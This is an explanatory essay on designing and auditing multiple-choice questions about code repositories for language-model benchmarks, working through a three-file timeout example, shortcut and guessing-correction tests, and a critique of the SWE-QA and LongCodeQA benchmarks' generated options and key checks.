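# Multiple-choice wrong answers that test understanding across files in language-model benchmarks

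## What a wrong option can and cannot test

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many programming benchmarks ask a model to write or repair code. Others ask questions about existing code, usually a repository, which is the collection of files that makes up a software project. Some of these questions are multiple-choice, and if the wrong answers are implausible, a model can reject them without reading the code. Some benchmarks therefore include wrong answers meant to look right to a model that has read one file but missed another.

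A multiple-choice question consists of a stem, which asks the question, and a list of options. The option the scorer counts as correct is the key, and the others are distractors. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with a question Q that has a set of correct answers, often a large one because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. The test shows the model one of these answers, a, along with wrong answers w₁ to wₙ, and the model scores only by choosing a.

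Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a program only has to compare two letters. Deciding whether two paragraphs about retry logic mean the same thing takes a human or a second model. Chandak and colleagues say benchmark designers choose the format because it is fast, objective and easy to automate. American schools adopted it a century ago for similar reasons. According to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the schools wanted a faster alternative to essays, and people called the new papers "objective type examinations".

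A correct letter shows only that the model separated the key from these particular distractors. Exam writers therefore want each distractor to match a likely mistake. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of pupils' answers, gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3, where the key is 5/6. A pupil who adds the numerators and then the denominators gets the distractor 2/5, whereas 1/5 matches no obvious mistake. An option like 2/5, written to attract people or models that make one particular error, is a targeted distractor. Not every benchmark author takes such care. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

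### Following a value through three files

A definition is the code that gives a name its meaning, such as a line that sets a constant's value or a block that specifies what a function does. An import makes a name from one file usable in another. A call runs a function, usually passing it values. An override replaces something that would otherwise apply, as when a caller passes its own number instead of the default, or a subclass supplies its own version of an inherited method.

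Tracing a dependency across files means following the links between them until they determine the answer. *SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes how developers do this every day. They find a function call in one file, open another to see what the function does with its parameters, then follow the returned value into further modules. Each step that connects information in one place to information in another is called a hop.

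Here is a constructed example, with three short Python files.

```python
# config.py
DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30               # seconds

# client.py
from config import DEFAULT_TIMEOUT

def fetch(url, timeout=DEFAULT_TIMEOUT):
    for attempt in range(3):
        if send(url, timeout):     # one request; True if it succeeds
            return True
        timeout = timeout * 2
    return False

# job.py
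from client import fetch

fetch("/report", timeout=5)
```

The question is what timeout, in seconds, the third attempt uses when job.py runs and the first two attempts fail. The options are 5, 20, 30 and 120.

The call in job.py passes 5 to the function, so the default of 30 never applies. The first attempt waits 5 seconds, the second 10 and the third 20, so the correct answer is 20. A model that skips job.py starts from 30 and answers 120. A model that skips client.py misses the doubling and answers 5. A model that reads only config.py answers 30.

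Deleting the override changes the last line to `fetch("/report")` and the correct answer to 120. The question and the options stay the same. The table shows the answer that follows from each selection of files, before and after the deletion.

| Files read | Override present | Override deleted |
|---|---|---|
| config.py | 30 | 30 |
| client.py | four times an unknown value | four times an unknown value |
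| job.py | 5 | no value |
| config.py, client.py | 120 | 120 |
| config.py, job.py | 5 | 30 |
| client.py, job.py | 20 | four times an unknown value |
| all three | 20 | 120 |

A model that never opens job.py gets the same input in both versions. If it always gives the same answer, it gets at most one version right. If it picks 20 or 120 with equal probability each time, it gets both right a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomising does better.

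The table also shows that the original question draws on three files but can be answered from two. A model that reads client.py and job.py can reach 20 without opening config.py, because the override makes the default irrelevant. The altered question can be answered without job.py, since config.py and client.py together give 120. The distractor 5 is also a less exact diagnosis than it seemed, because a model will choose it whether it has read job.py alone or both job.py and config.py.

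Comparing the two versions tests only whether a model used job.py. To test the use of config.py, a question writer can start from the version without the override and change the default from 30 to 5, which changes the correct answer from 120 back to 20. To test the use of client.py, the writer can start from the original version and delete the line that doubles the timeout, which changes the correct answer to 5. All four versions can use the same four options.

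Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed this kind of editing as a general practice. Experts make small changes to an existing test item that keep its surface quirks but typically change the correct answer. A model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. The team edited items from ten datasets by hand and found that, for many of them, about a person-week of work could produce roughly 1,000 edited items. Models did worse on the edited items than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues say the method can only reveal failure, so a model that gets all four timeout versions right might still get a fifth wrong.

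### Three kinds of shortcut, and a fourth

A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without the reasoning the question's author wants to test. It helps to sort shortcuts by how much the model has to see to use them.

Some shortcuts need only the options. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) examines one of these, in which particular words appear more often in correct options than in wrong ones. The timeout question has a subtler leak. Its options form two pairs, 5 with 20 and 30 with 120, and in each pair the larger number is four times the smaller. That pattern suggests two starting values and one operation. A model that assumes the operation was applied is left with 20 and 120. If that assumption is right, choosing between them at random gives it a 50% chance of answering correctly, compared with 25% for choosing among all four. These distractors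 are good because each comes from an unfinished or misdirected version of the right calculation, but for the same reason they hint at that calculation when seen together.

The choices-only test looks for such leaks by showing the model the options without the question or the code. A model can choose correctly for different reasons. Balepur and colleagues discuss an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might work out that the question must be about recycling, which is closer to answering it. Their toolkit therefore flags a question only if models find the correct option *and* fail to reconstruct the question. This leniency makes less sense for code, because a model that correctly guesses the stem of the timeout question still hasn't read any of the files.

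Other shortcuts need the question as well as the options. The words "third attempt" in the question hint at two doublings, which confirms the factor of four. More seriously, a model may remember a popular repository from its training data, or know that libraries of a certain kind usually default to 30 seconds. The no-context test shows the model the question and the options but not the code, so any score above chance must come from memory, general knowledge or clues in the wording.

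Some questions seem to need several files but can be answered from fewer. The partial-context test checks for this by supplying the question, the options and only some of the files. Three files allow six incomplete selections, not counting the empty one, and six files allow 62, so testing every selection soon takes many runs. Leaving out one file at a time takes only one run per file. For the original timeout question that means three runs, and the run without config.py shows that the question can be answered without that file.

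A benchmark passes one of these tests if the model does no better than chance on the reduced input. How close to chance counts as a pass depends on the number of questions. *Getting Lucky* (Foley, 2016) works through the case of 100 questions with four options each. Someone guessing blindly averages 25 correct and gets 30 or more about 15% of the time. The score has to reach 33 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. A choices-only score of 30% on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence that the model does better than chance.

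Passing one test does not mean passing another. A clean choices-only result does not guarantee a clean no-context result, since the question may supply what the options lacked. The reverse inference can also fail, because a model with more to read may not ignore the extra material. A model given config.py and client.py from the original timeout question will compute 120 every time and score zero. The partial-context result is then clean, although anyone who notices the factor of four can still score 50% from the options alone.

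Passing the choices-only test with one model does not mean a set of questions will pass with another. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the test on 11,990 questions from the examination for Ukrainian appellate judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed every question it answered correctly five or more times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same set, also from the options alone.

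Raw scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct answer to 29% of the questions, so its score of 29.2% could be mistaken for a small leak. When Ovcharov subtracts the score each model would get from its position habit alone, Llama's advantage almost disappears.

Only one set of questions in his study held up when the strongest models took the choices-only test, and it was not produced by filtering. In LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law examinations, the four-choice questions list numbered statements in the stem and offer options such as "i and iii". Without the stem, the options contain nothing a model could recognise, and GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%. A code benchmark could copy this design, but the content would move from the options into the question, where it can be checked with the no-context test but not the choices-only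 test.

None of the three tests detects a fourth kind of shortcut, which needs the whole input but uses it only superficially. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* gives the example of choosing the option that shares the most words with the question and the text. For the timeout question, the rule "choose the smallest option that appears in none of the files" gives the correct answer, 20, and requires no understanding of what a timeout is.

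*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this problem in SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier researchers had classed examples as "hard" if a model could not solve them from the second sentence alone. When Feng and colleagues gave such a model a few trivial patterns from the first sentence, it solved 15% of these examples. Editing the code is a better test here. Once the override is deleted, the number 5 no longer appears in any file, so the rule of choosing the smallest absent option picks 5, but the correct answer is 120.

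Models can sometimes answer correctly from partial input, such as the options alone, but the evidence suggests that they mostly don't rely on this shortcut when they see the full question. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that, on inference tasks like SNLI, models with the full input largely succeeded on examples edited so that a partial-input model would get them wrong. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set of 820 questions from commonsense datasets with high choices-only scores. They tested 12 language models and found no sign that the models relied on the options alone when they could see the question. A failed choices-only test is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it does not prove that the model earned that score through the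 shortcut.

### Correcting for guesses

Even a benchmark without shortcuts gives away some points, since a model that picks blindly among k options is right one time in k. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. If it knows a share p of the answers, its expected accuracy a is p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives

p = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

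The best score on the multiple-choice benchmark by Elkoussy and Perez, 74.41% with four options, becomes (0.7441 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 66%.

School testing has long used the same correction in another form. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) writes it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers, and C the number of choices per question. If nobody leaves a blank, dividing this by the number of questions gives p. Recent benchmarks use the correction mainly to put different formats on one scale. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests understanding of audiovisual art, applies it because its questions vary in the number of options. *FactoryBench* (2026), which covers industrial machines, gives the example of a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing when chance is one half but is better than guessing when chance is one quarter.

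The correction for guessing is fine for putting formats on a common scale. Using it to estimate how much a model knows requires assuming that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among all the options, and targeted distractors are designed to prevent that. Frary called "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer because examinees who can rule out one or two options gain points that the formula doesn't remove. He also noted the opposite case, in which an examinee firmly believes a distractor.

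Writers of good distractors try to make anyone who lacks the knowledge believe that a wrong option is correct. Foley points out that a teacher with very weak pupils might, ethics aside, get the best scores by having them guess at random instead of trying. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* likewise notes that examinees of low ability can score below the guessing rate because they rely on poor judgment.

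A model that always skips job.py gets every question of the original timeout type wrong. Its corrected score is −33%, which cannot be a share of anything, and it ranks below a model that reads nothing and guesses, even though it read two files and did the arithmetic correctly. In practice, scores below chance have several possible causes. The smallest model that Elkoussy and Perez tested scored 19.94%, too far below 25% to be explained by chance on 9,072 questions, but a fixed preference for one letter or answers in an unreadable format could lower a score as much as distractors do. A score below chance is not a good sign in a choices-only test either. When Ovcharov replaced the distractors in a sample of questions with correct answers from other questions, one model's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A model could exploit that set too, by avoiding its own first choice.

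The correction can also give the same score to two very different models. Suppose a benchmark has many questions like the original timeout question. Model A traces the value correctly on half of them and skips the file with the override on the rest. Model B traces nothing, but uses the pattern in the options to rule out two and guesses between the other two. Both score 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%. They also make the same kind of mistake, since every wrong answer from either model is the option that corresponds to 120 in the original question. Deleting the overrides distinguishes the models, because Model A then gets every altered question right and Model B gets half of them right. Model A answers both versions of a question correctly half the time, and Model B does so a quarter of the time.

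## SWE-QA: wrong options written by a language model

A person writing a single question, like the one about timeouts, can match each wrong answer to a skipped file by hand. Elkoussy and Perez needed wrong answers for 9,072 questions, so they had a small language model write them, along with the questions and correct answers. They presented the result, SWE-QA, at a conference on language resources in May 2026. They claim that its "targeted distractors" separate true understanding across pieces of code from superficial pattern matching. They also published their prompts, so readers can compare this claim with the instructions they gave the model.

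### From repository to question

Elkoussy and Perez took the code from 12 open-source Python projects in SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs. The projects include Django, Matplotlib, scikit-learn and Requests. They first split every file into non-overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters, or roughly 30 lines. The splitter cuts at blank lines and at the start of a class or function where possible, and elsewhere, such as at commas, only when it has to.

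They then turned each file into an abstract syntax tree, the structured form Python converts code into before running it. From the tree, a program can list the names a file declares and the functions it calls without running the code. Elkoussy and Perez matched both lists to the chunks to find which chunk defines each entity (a class, function, method, variable or constant) and which chunks use it.

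This map gives two types of question. A Declaration-and-Call question uses two chunks, one that defines an entity and one that uses it. An Interacting-Entity question uses three chunks and is about two entities that work together. HotpotQA, a dataset of questions meant to draw on several Wikipedia articles, inspired these types, though many of its questions turned out not to need the second article. Elkoussy and Perez capped each type at 600 questions per repository and ended up with 4,584 Declaration-and-Call questions and 4,488 Interacting-Entity questions.

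The procedure Elkoussy and Perez describe doesn't require the chunks to come from different files. In Matplotlib's *axes_size.py*, for example, multiplying a size by a number calls a class named Fraction, which the same file defines several thousand characters later. The definition and the use therefore fall in different chunks, which is all a Declaration-and-Call question needs. Elkoussy and Perez mark SWE-QA as "cross-file" when they compare it with other benchmarks, but they don't report how many of its questions span more than one file.

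Elkoussy and Perez generated the questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with three billion parameters. For a Declaration-and-Call question, the prompt contains the code, the name of one entity and an instruction to write a short question about that entity's purpose, behaviour, interactions, possible improvements or the like. They say their prompts specify the multi-hop reasoning they want, but this one doesn't. A question about what a class is for would satisfy the prompt even if a comment in one chunk contained the answer. Questions about improvements are even riskier, because developers can reasonably disagree about the answer.

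The prompt for Interacting-Entity questions is closer to the stated goal. The model is given the definitions of both entities and the code where they interact, and is told to write a question about their relationship. But the suggested subjects are design, abstraction, dependencies and side effects, and at least the first two can be interpreted in many ways.

Elkoussy and Perez also mention a refinement step that checked whether questions were clear and needed several hops. They don't say how questions were judged or how many were rejected. This matters because such questions are easy to write badly. Reviewers for *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of 500 questions about large repositories, discarded more than half of the candidate questions, mostly because they could be answered without real engagement with the repository.

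### How the model wrote the options

Llama wrote the correct answer in three rounds. It first used the chunks and the question to write a thorough answer that covered how the code works, important design decisions and possible pitfalls. It then cut this down to a short, direct answer. After writing all three distractors in a single call, it rewrote the correct answer to match them.

The distractor prompt includes the code, the question and the correct answer, and sets five conditions. Each distractor must be relevant to the code and the question, and each must represent a different level of Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to sort learning goals from simple recall up to evaluation and creation. It must be plausible, something "a well-meaning but mistaken student might select", and must not be obviously wrong. It should also resemble the correct answer in structure or terminology.

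None of these conditions mentions files, chunks or hops. The prompt contains no instruction to write one distractor for a reader who missed the definition and another for a reader who missed the call. Bloom's taxonomy ranks what tasks demand of a learner and does not classify mistakes, so labelling a distractor "Applying" doesn't identify the mistake that would lead someone to choose it. The labels may also be missing from the public data. *SWE-QA Project Teaser*, the project's web page, lists the fields of each question, including its category and repository, but no label for the distractors.

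The idea of a mistaken student is more promising, but this model probably can't apply it well. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) summarises earlier research on mathematics questions, in which language models wrote valid distractors but often failed to anticipate common student errors. Also, a student who has read both files may still misunderstand inheritance, and a distractor based on that misconception tests knowledge of Python rather than whether the student has read both files.

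Some distractors may happen to match the answer a model would give after skipping one chunk, since many plausible wrong answers about code are half right. A more reliable way to get such distractors would be to show a model only one of the two chunks, have it answer the question in its own words, and use any wrong answer as a distractor. We would then know which chunk was missing when the model produced each distractor.

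The first answer is thorough by design, and even a shortened version could stand out by its length or tone. The last step, rewriting the key in the style of the distractors, should remove much of that difference. But the conditions also create a pattern that restyling can't remove. Suppose the key is "the cache empties on every write". Natural near-misses are "the cache fills on every write", "the cache empties on every read" and "the log empties on every write". Each distractor differs from the key in one word and from the other distractors in two, so someone who has never seen the question can pick the key by choosing the option closest to all the others.

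This example is invented, and SWE-QA's options may be less regular. Still, the model is prompted to make the distractors similar to the key, and then to make the key similar to the distractors, so the key is the only option with a direct link to each of the others. The key has also been rewritten two more times than the distractors. Rewriting can leave traces, such as extra qualifications that keep a sentence true, and it can introduce errors. The prompt requires the new version to remain "fully correct", but Elkoussy and Perez describe no separate check that it does.

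### The Scaled example

Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the benchmark with a question about Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. One chunk contains the class `Scaled`, which describes the size of one part of a figure. Its `get_size` method returns a relative size and an absolute size, and the absolute size is always 0. The other chunk comes from a demonstration script that uses `Size.Scaled(1.)`. They say a correct answer must trace how the zero affects the layout.

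The script is short enough to work through. In Matplotlib's *Axes with a fixed physical size*, the figure is six inches wide, and the script divides the width into `Fixed(1.0)`, `Scaled(1.)` and `Fixed(.2)`. The fixed pieces are padding, measured in inches, and the chart goes in the middle. To find its width one needs a third file, Matplotlib's *axes_divider.py*, where a class called Divider looks for the factor k that makes the pieces fill the figure:

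sum of (relative size × k + absolute size) = total width.

The padding takes up 1.2 inches and the relative sizes add up to 1, so k = (6 − 1.2)/1 = 4.8, and the chart is 4.8 inches wide. The height is the same, because the padding above and below also adds up to 1.2 inches.

If get_size returned some other absolute size, a, instead of 0, k would be 4.8 − a, and the width of the chart would be 1 × (4.8 − a) + a, which is still 4.8. The zero therefore has no effect on the layout in this script. Neither does the 1 in `Scaled(1.)`, since `Scaled(2.)` would halve k and leave the chart the same size. A single scaled piece gets whatever space the fixed pieces leave. The zero would matter in a figure with two scaled pieces of different weights.

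The intended answer is presumably that a zero absolute size lets the chart stretch to fill the remaining space, which is a fair description of what Scaled is for. But "the zero makes no difference here" is also defensible, and arguably better. If both were among the options, a model that did the algebra could choose the second and be marked wrong.

The example is also a poor illustration of two chunks that depend on each other. Neither chunk contains the rule for sharing out the space, so a model has to recall Divider from its training data or guess the rule from the words "fixed" and "scaled". The comment at the top of *axes_size.py* refers readers to Divider for how the two numbers are used. The first chunk's contribution also needs no tracing, because the description of Scaled, just below the class name, already gives the absolute part as 0.

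It is not hard to write better options for the same code. The question could ask how wide the chart is in inches and offer 0, 1, 4.8 and 6. A model that sees only the class might mistake the absolute size for the final size and answer 0. One that sees only the script might read `Scaled(1.)` next to the comment that sizes are in inches and answer 1. A model that leaves out the padding would answer 6. The question would also have to include the relevant part of Divider as a third chunk so that a model could derive the correct answer, 4.8.

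The chunk size makes that harder. Divider is several times longer than a 1,000-character chunk, so the chunk that declares it would contain its opening documentation, and the calculation of k would be in a later one. Elkoussy and Perez say that their chunks typically keep functions and classes whole, which is plausible for short ones, but they list the fixed chunk size as a limitation.

### What the checks could catch

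Elkoussy and Perez call the distractors "carefully validated", but the only check they describe for the distractors themselves is that there are three in the right format. People also reviewed the prompts' output on a subset of questions before the full run, but a prompt that works on a sample can still produce thousands of bad questions. Elkoussy and Perez don't report how large the subset was or what share of its questions were good.

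A model can check whether a distractor is really wrong. The pipeline in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses one to rate each question from 1 to 5 for having exactly one correct answer. Of the questions with the top rating, 95% were correct, compared with 51% of those with the lowest. A second model rewrites the distractors of any question that scores below 4. SWE-QA has no comparable step.

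Elkoussy and Perez checked the answer keys after testing 15 models on SWE-QA. They set aside the three weakest models and used the answers of the other 12 as votes. They counted a question as mislabelled if fewer than three models chose the key and at least 11 of the 12 agreed on another option. This flagged 66 questions, or 0.7% of the total. They looked at ten of these, found that the models' choice was right each time, and changed the key in all 66.

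If 11 of 12 models agree on an option other than the key, as the second condition requires, at most one can have chosen the key. The first condition therefore adds nothing unless it also counts the three models left out. Ten successes out of ten are reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 15 of the 66 changes were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no errors about 6% of the time. More importantly, Elkoussy and Perez report no such sample from the 9,006 questions that the rule left unchanged.

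They would include several kinds of bad question. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a review of errors in a widely used knowledge test, distinguishes questions with a wrong key from those with no correct answer, several correct answers, or unclear wording. The voting rule targets only wrong keys. When a question has two defensible options, models that answer it correctly will tend to split between them or all choose the key, and neither result triggers a correction. If no option is correct, a unanimous vote can only replace one wrong key with another.

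The most common bad questions are probably those with two good answers. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to write 8,090 multiple-choice questions about British public health guidance, and human experts reviewed 800 of them. The experts judged about 5.5% of those to be ambiguous or invalid, usually because a distractor was as good an answer as the key. The models tested still chose the key on 60% of the invalid questions on average. At that rate, 11 of 12 models would rarely agree on a different option, so a voting rule would miss most of the bad questions.

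At the same rate, SWE-QA would have about 500 bad questions. The true number could be higher, because a much smaller model wrote SWE-QA and its questions are more open to interpretation. It could also be lower, because code often settles a question that guidance leaves vague. Only a human review could determine the number, and Elkoussy and Perez recommend more human annotation to make the labels more reliable.

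The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, because a highly effective distractor that fools 11 of 12 models becomes the new key. Models' mistakes are related, which makes this much more likely than it would be otherwise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a general knowledge test with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would agree a third of the time. The figure is 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

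SWE-QA's 12 voters are also less independent than 12 unrelated models would be. Three are the same model, gpt-oss-20b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and their scores lie within about half a point of one another. Two more are versions of Qwen3-4B, and two are versions of Phi-4-mini. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture make more similar errors. Another voter, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was judging its own answers.

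Most of the 66 corrections are probably right, and they change any model's score by less than a percentage point. But they provide very little evidence about the quality of the other questions.

### The scores

The main experiment used the oracle setting, in which each model received exactly the chunks from which Llama had written the question, so it didn't have to search for anything. The table shows scores in per cent for eight of the 15 models that Elkoussy and Perez tested.

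| Model | Overall | Declaration-and-Call | Interacting-Entity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.41 | 78.75 | 69.98 | 8.8 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 72.00 | 75.32 | 68.60 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.05 | 74.58 | 65.41 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 66.15 | 66.79 | 65.50 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.41 | 69.85 | 54.81 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.98 | 68.23 | 53.58 | 14.7 |
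| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.78 | 48.32 | 43.18 | 5.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 19.94 | 19.28 | 20.61 | −1.3 |

All 15 models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind the best of late 2026, so the 74.41% score doesn't show what current models can do. Scores on this benchmark seem to have been published only for those 15. Newer results under the name SWE-QA may be for a different benchmark by Peng and colleagues, which has the same name but uses written answers. For instance, *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) reports results on 720 questions from that benchmark, with a language model judging the answers.

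Most models did better on Declaration-and-Call questions than on Interacting-Entity questions, usually by 5 to 15 points. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that reasoning about entities in three places is substantially harder than tracing a single one. They may well be right, but the two types also came from different prompts. The Interacting-Entity prompt steers questions towards design and abstraction, where the answer marked correct is more likely to be a matter of opinion. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from question quality.

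The model ranking gives some reason to doubt the benchmark's quality. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 11 points below gemma-3-4b-it, which has four billion. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 7.6 points below the version of the same model without extended reasoning, and most of the loss was on Interacting-Entity questions. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that long reasoning in small models may multiply errors. They also suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may find it harder to connect information because it uses only some of its parameters on any given piece of text, though they call this a preliminary observation.

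Another possible explanation is that some of the questions are flawed. A three-billion-parameter model wrote the keys, and a stronger model that reasons carefully may find a flaw in a key or a good argument for a distractor. It would then lose points for reading the code more closely than the smaller model did. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but experts could find out by answering a few hundred of the questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and the keys disagree.

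Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote the test, came fourth and, unlike the models ranked near it, did almost equally well on both types of question. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that something in its architecture helps with interacting entities. They don't discuss whether it did well because it wrote the test. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote benchmarks and took each other's. Relative to the group's average score, models did about 10% better on mathematics tests they had written than on tests written by humans, and about 6% better on language understanding. The main cause was wrong answer keys, because a model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to repeat it when it takes the test.

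Even so, the model that wrote the options chose one other than the key on about a third of the questions when given the same code. Presumably it sometimes failed to identify a correct answer that it had written earlier, but in other cases the keyed answer may have been incorrect.

The obvious place to look for such cases is among the questions that nearly every model missed. On about 900 questions, roughly a tenth of the benchmark, at most three models answered correctly. Elkoussy and Perez interpret this as a useful spread of difficulty. They discuss three questions that no model got right except one or both of two top models, Llama-3.3-70B and gemma-3-4b-it.

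One of the three concerns whether setting the range of the vertical axis in Matplotlib interacts with the tight_layout parameter in a way that changes the figure, and if so, how. Tight layout adjusts the margins so that labels fit. A new range can change the labels and so, indirectly, the margins. "No direct interaction" and "yes, through the labels" are therefore both reasonable answers.

Another question is how the order of inheritance in a class D, which inherits from B and then C, affects type checking and instantiation in its subclasses E and F. Much of the answer is general knowledge of Python. The order determines whose methods take precedence, including the one that sets up a new object. The question also presupposes that the order affects type checking, but under Python's ordinary type check, an instance of E counts as both a B and a C in either order.

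The third is about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and asks whether a function that filters metadata introduces "unnecessary dependencies or side effects" that could affect how a certain class behaves. Two competent developers could disagree about whether a dependency is unnecessary.

These may still be good questions if their options are precise enough. But when 13 or more of 15 models choose an answer other than the key, that suggests the question is hard, flawed or both. Manrique and colleagues inspected the ten hardest questions in their legal benchmark for faults. Two depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine, and one had an option that gave different numbers in words and in figures. Elkoussy and Perez describe what makes their hardest questions difficult, but they report no comparable search for faults.

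### Comprehension or pattern matching

Elkoussy and Perez ran two further experiments, neither of which tests the claim about pattern matching. In the first, they added irrelevant chunks to the relevant ones. They also call these chunks "distractors", but the chunks are distractor passages, extra material to read rather than answer options. To select them, the researchers used a search program to rank all the chunks in the repository by how well they matched the question, then took high-ranking ones that were not relevant.

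The scores hardly changed. Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.1 points, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 1.26 and gemma-3-4b-it lost 1.37. Elkoussy and Perez tested only these three models in this setting. Llama-3.3-70B gained 0.63 points on Interacting-Entity questions, which they suggest may be because the noise helps a model rule out wrong options. That gain is about 28 questions out of 4,488, so it could easily be chance.

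This result could mean that the models are good at ignoring irrelevant code, or that they don't use the code much in the first place. A few extra chunks would barely affect a model that answers from the question, the options and what it learned about Matplotlib in training. Running each model once without any code would distinguish between the two explanations. This test would be especially informative because the 12 repositories are very popular, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models saw them in training.

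The paper doesn't report a no-context, choices-only or partial-context test. The project's web page doesn't mention these tests either, and it lists only two versions of the questions, one with the relevant chunks and one with distractor passages added. So the claim that SWE-QA separates comprehension from pattern matching rests on the design of its options, and the prompts don't support it. The claim could still be true despite the prompts if models scored near 25% without the code and not much higher with one of the two chunks.

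The second experiment came close to a partial-context test. Elkoussy and Perez measured how well the search program finds the relevant chunks. Its top ten results contained, on average, 45% of the chunks a question needs. They did not give those ten chunks to the models. If they had, most questions would have been missing at least one relevant chunk, and the scores would have shown how much that mattered. A better-controlled version would drop one relevant chunk at a time.

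Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge several other limits. The benchmark covers only Python and chains of two or three hops. A larger model might have written better or more varied questions. They used one standard prompt for every model, which may have disadvantaged some, and they have no human scores for comparison.

One limitation is that Elkoussy and Perez built the questions from syntax trees, which show only the relationships that are explicit in the text of the code. Many programming tools use the same information. They let a developer jump from a function's name to its definition or list every place that calls it, and some AI coding systems can use the same commands. The design of a Declaration-and-Call question almost guarantees that jumping to the definition will retrieve the missing chunk. Elkoussy and Perez warn that a system with such tools would have a built-in advantage that may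 not reflect better understanding.

The advantage doesn't affect the scores in the table, because in the oracle setting every model receives the right chunks. It would matter in a comparison of systems that search the repository themselves, and would probably make the ones with these tools look better than they are, since real projects also contain connections that no syntax tree shows. The Matplotlib example has one. Divider works out the layout by calling get_size on each piece of the figure, and *axes_size.py* contains nine different methods with that name. Which one runs depends on the objects the script passes in, so a syntax tree shows that Divider calls something named get_size, but not that the call leads to Scaled.

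## LongCodeQA: removing questions that need no repository

Elkoussy and Perez published no scores for models that answered without the code. Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) tested models this way while building *LongCodeBench* and removed the questions a model got right. In one half of LongCodeBench, models fix bugs. In the other half, LongCodeQA, a model receives a whole Python repository and a four-option question about it. The repositories range from about 32,000 to 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

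### From issue to question

The questions come from GitHub issues, public threads where users report problems or ask for help and developers reply. Rando and colleagues gave GPT-4 closed issues with their comments and asked whether each was essentially about clarifying a concept in the codebase. If so, GPT-4 rewrote it as a question with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They instructed it to reject issues about bug fixes, feature requests, installation trouble or general programming.

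The questions then went through two filters. First, the model, which the paper's main text calls GPT-4 and its appendix calls GPT-4o, read each question with its options and judged, without answering, whether an accurate answer needed detailed knowledge of the repository. In a trial on about 60 questions, this step lowered Jamba 1.5 Large's accuracy from 92.9% to 62.3%, so the discarded questions were much easier than the rest. The second filter was the no-context test, applied to the remaining questions.

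Rando and colleagues found that general coding knowledge was enough to answer 64% of the generated questions. Only 3.99% of the issues became usable questions. The final set has 443 questions from 98 repositories, which implies a starting pool of roughly 11,000 issues. Benchmarks of this kind commonly discard a large share of their candidates, as *RepoProbe* did. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark about very long documents, kept 1,519 of 3,550 machine-written candidates. Its no-context filter rejected more of them than any other check.

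Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 wrote the question, the correct answer and the distractors from the issue discussion alone. Rando and colleagues chose this for fairness, because they didn't want the benchmark to benefit from access to the repository during its construction. The larger repositories also wouldn't have fit whole within GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens.

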